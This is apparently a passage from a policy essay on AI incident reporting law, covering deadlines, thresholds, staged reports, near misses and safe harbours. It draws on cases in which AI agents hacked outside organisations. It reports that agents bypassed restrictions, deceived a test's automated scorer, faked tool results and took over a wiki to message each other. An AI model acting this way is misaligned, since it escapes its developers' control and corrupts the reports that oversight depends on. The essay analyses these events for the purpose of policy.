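Other developers can also act on a report. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to run the search that found break-ins by its own models. If OpenAI had said nothing until its technical report in late August, Anthropic would probably have started about a month later, and the affected organisations would have gone that month without knowing about the break-ins. Meta also disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, though it is not clear that OpenAI's disclosure was the reason.

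This is good evidence for telling other developers quickly, but weaker evidence for a short deadline to tell an agency. Anthropic reacted to a public announcement, and might have learned nothing if OpenAI had only sent a confidential report to a regulator. GovAI points out that the EU regime does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. A 72-hour deadline would therefore do more good if the agency also had to pass on a short warning to other developers, with the company's name removed if necessary.

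Third, a report can preserve evidence. When a platform reports child abuse under US law, it must also keep the reported material for one year. The period was 90 days until 2024. An AI incident report could create a similar duty. In the clinic's case, the developer's copy of the delete command expires on day 30, so even a vague early notice that required the developer to keep the copy would be more useful than a precise report on day 45.

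### What haste can damage

False reports can harm people who have no say in whether a report is made. In 2021, Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, as *The New York Times* reported the following year. Chatbot conversations can be even harder to interpret than photographs.

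The law should therefore set separate thresholds for reporting an incident and reporting a user. An incident report can describe a model, an action and a harm without naming a customer, so a mistaken one mostly wastes time. If a mistaken report about a user costs that person and the police the equivalent of $950,000, and failing to make a warranted report costs the same, the threshold for reporting rises from 5% to 50%. The harm from missed violence can far exceed that amount, which is why OpenAI's decision in the Tumbler Ridge case was so difficult.

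A short deadline can also distract the people trying to stop the harm. Arnold and Llerena think only a small group of severe incidents needs a rapid response from the police and others, and that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow more time. They suggest sending a simple notice first when a full report would interfere with repairs.

Companies may also conclude that openness puts them at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is largely voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Events in Europe since then fit this warning. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found the documents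 insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The regulator had good reason to ask for more, but another company watching this might still decide to define "serious incident" as narrowly as possible.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His office added that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

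Arnold and Llerena go through the statute and find the question closer than that. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, none of which occurred. The fourth has three conditions:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is arguable, because the agents bypassed restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task.
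2. The deception happened outside a test designed to produce it. This is probably true, since the test measured hacking ability and was not meant to make agents deceive OpenAI.
3. The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

They wrote in July, before METR published its review. METR found that agents had tried to deceive the test's automated scorer and had faked some tool results, which strengthens the case for the first condition. The third condition remains doubtful. It is also circular, because a state often needs a detailed report to judge whether an incident shows increased risk, but under this condition it receives one only if the risk is already established.

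The narrow wording was partly deliberate. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, will leave the same gap because they use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

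OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the incident was reportable, although future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it was not, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty applies only to models already there. His argument fits the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack, but it is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if that was already on the market.

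A second dispute is whether the breach caused the kind of harm the Act covers. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably fits none of these. The Commission's non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI therefore had a fairly clear commitment to report under the code, but a less certain duty under the Act.

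If a developer may wait to report harm until it has confirmed it, an inconclusive investigation can postpone the report indefinitely. In May 2026, according to independent security researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* established in September that the company had filed no incident report.

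In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and left about 18,000 posts there in two months, mostly to pass messages to each other. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report this, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived. The second account is stronger because it cites a named official. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

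Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki case met the legal definition either. OpenAI may have preferred reporting an unclear case to defending a narrow reading of it in public.

### Staged reports

A false report costs less under a staged system, in which the developer first sends a short notice marked as unconfirmed, then adds details or withdraws it. If this cut the cost of a false report in the worked example from $50,000 to $5,000, reporting at once would be better than investigating first whenever the chance that the report is true exceeded about 1.6%, down from 14%. Investigating first would make sense only between 1.5% and 1.6%, so the developer would rarely have a reason to wait.

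The EU code of practice already works this way, and Taylor Wessing (2025) says that providers of high-risk systems may also file an incomplete first report. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) covers draft guidance that would apply the idea to the hardest deadline by having providers report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, even if they did not yet know whether it was irreversible.

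Staged reporting has long been used for data breaches, which mainly shows that it is workable. Nobody appears to have measured whether it leads to earlier warnings. Staged reporting fails if agencies treat the first notice as a final account. If a regulator punished honest corrections, such as Anthropic's correction to its first account of its July findings, companies would learn to wait before reporting.

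### Near misses

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. US medical-device rules require manufacturers to report malfunctions that would likely cause death or serious injury if they happened again. In Everhart and colleagues' data, malfunctions made up about two-thirds of all reports.

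The main argument for near-miss reports is that they arrive before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the improvised message board in May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A duty to report that event might have forced someone to ask what it meant. Unlike the Act, the EU code mentions near misses, but according to Hennis, developers use them under the code only for their own risk assessments and updates, and need not report each one to the AI Office.

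The obvious difficulty is the number of reports. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten test runs. A developer running millions of tests could produce a very large number of similar events, and whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Reporting monthly totals by type, with immediate notice only for new or severe kinds, would avoid most of the burden. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest periodic reports that companies may anonymise and combine.

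Reports also have to lead to action. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) finds that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is linked to standardised corrective actions. An agency that only stored reports of near misses would add to developers' costs without making anyone safer.

### Safe harbours

Aviation has the best-known safe harbour. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will report their own mistakes when it is safe. It is hard to tell how many accidents the reports have prevented, because aviation became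 safer for many reasons at once.

Banking shows the risk of protecting reporters too broadly. US law shields banks from civil claims by customers they report, so a bank loses little by making a false accusation. In the threshold formula, a smaller F means more reports on weaker evidence. That is desirable when the reports describe a model's behaviour, but much less so when they accuse users.

AI developers who report incidents currently have little protection. act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, and the code of practice contains similar wording. Neither prevents an investigation or a lawsuit. A workable safe harbour might waive the penalty for late or incomplete reporting if the developer came forward first, but leave victims' claims untouched. No one has tried such a scheme with AI developers yet, so its effect on their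 willingness to report is unknown.

### Duties to search

None of these reforms helps if the developer never looks for harm. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, found the German wiki. Hennis points out that the EU code lists public forums among the places a developer may monitor, but monitoring them is optional.

Other fields differ on whether companies must search for harm or only report what they know about. US banks must monitor their customers' transactions, which helps explain why they file millions of reports. US platforms must report child abuse they know about but have no general duty to search for it. One reason is that if the government made a company search its users' private files, courts might treat the company as an agent of the police and exclude the evidence on constitutional grounds.

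That objection does not apply to a developer's records of its own tests, which contain no customers' conversations. Searches have also worked best on those records, although Anthropic's July search missed an incident because it left out some transcripts. A duty to search test records would therefore have to specify which records the developer must cover and how often, and require it to publish what it left out. The case for a duty to search customers' traffic is weaker because privacy matters more, zero data retention contracts leave gaps in the records, and a broad duty could lead developers to file many weak reports, as banks do.
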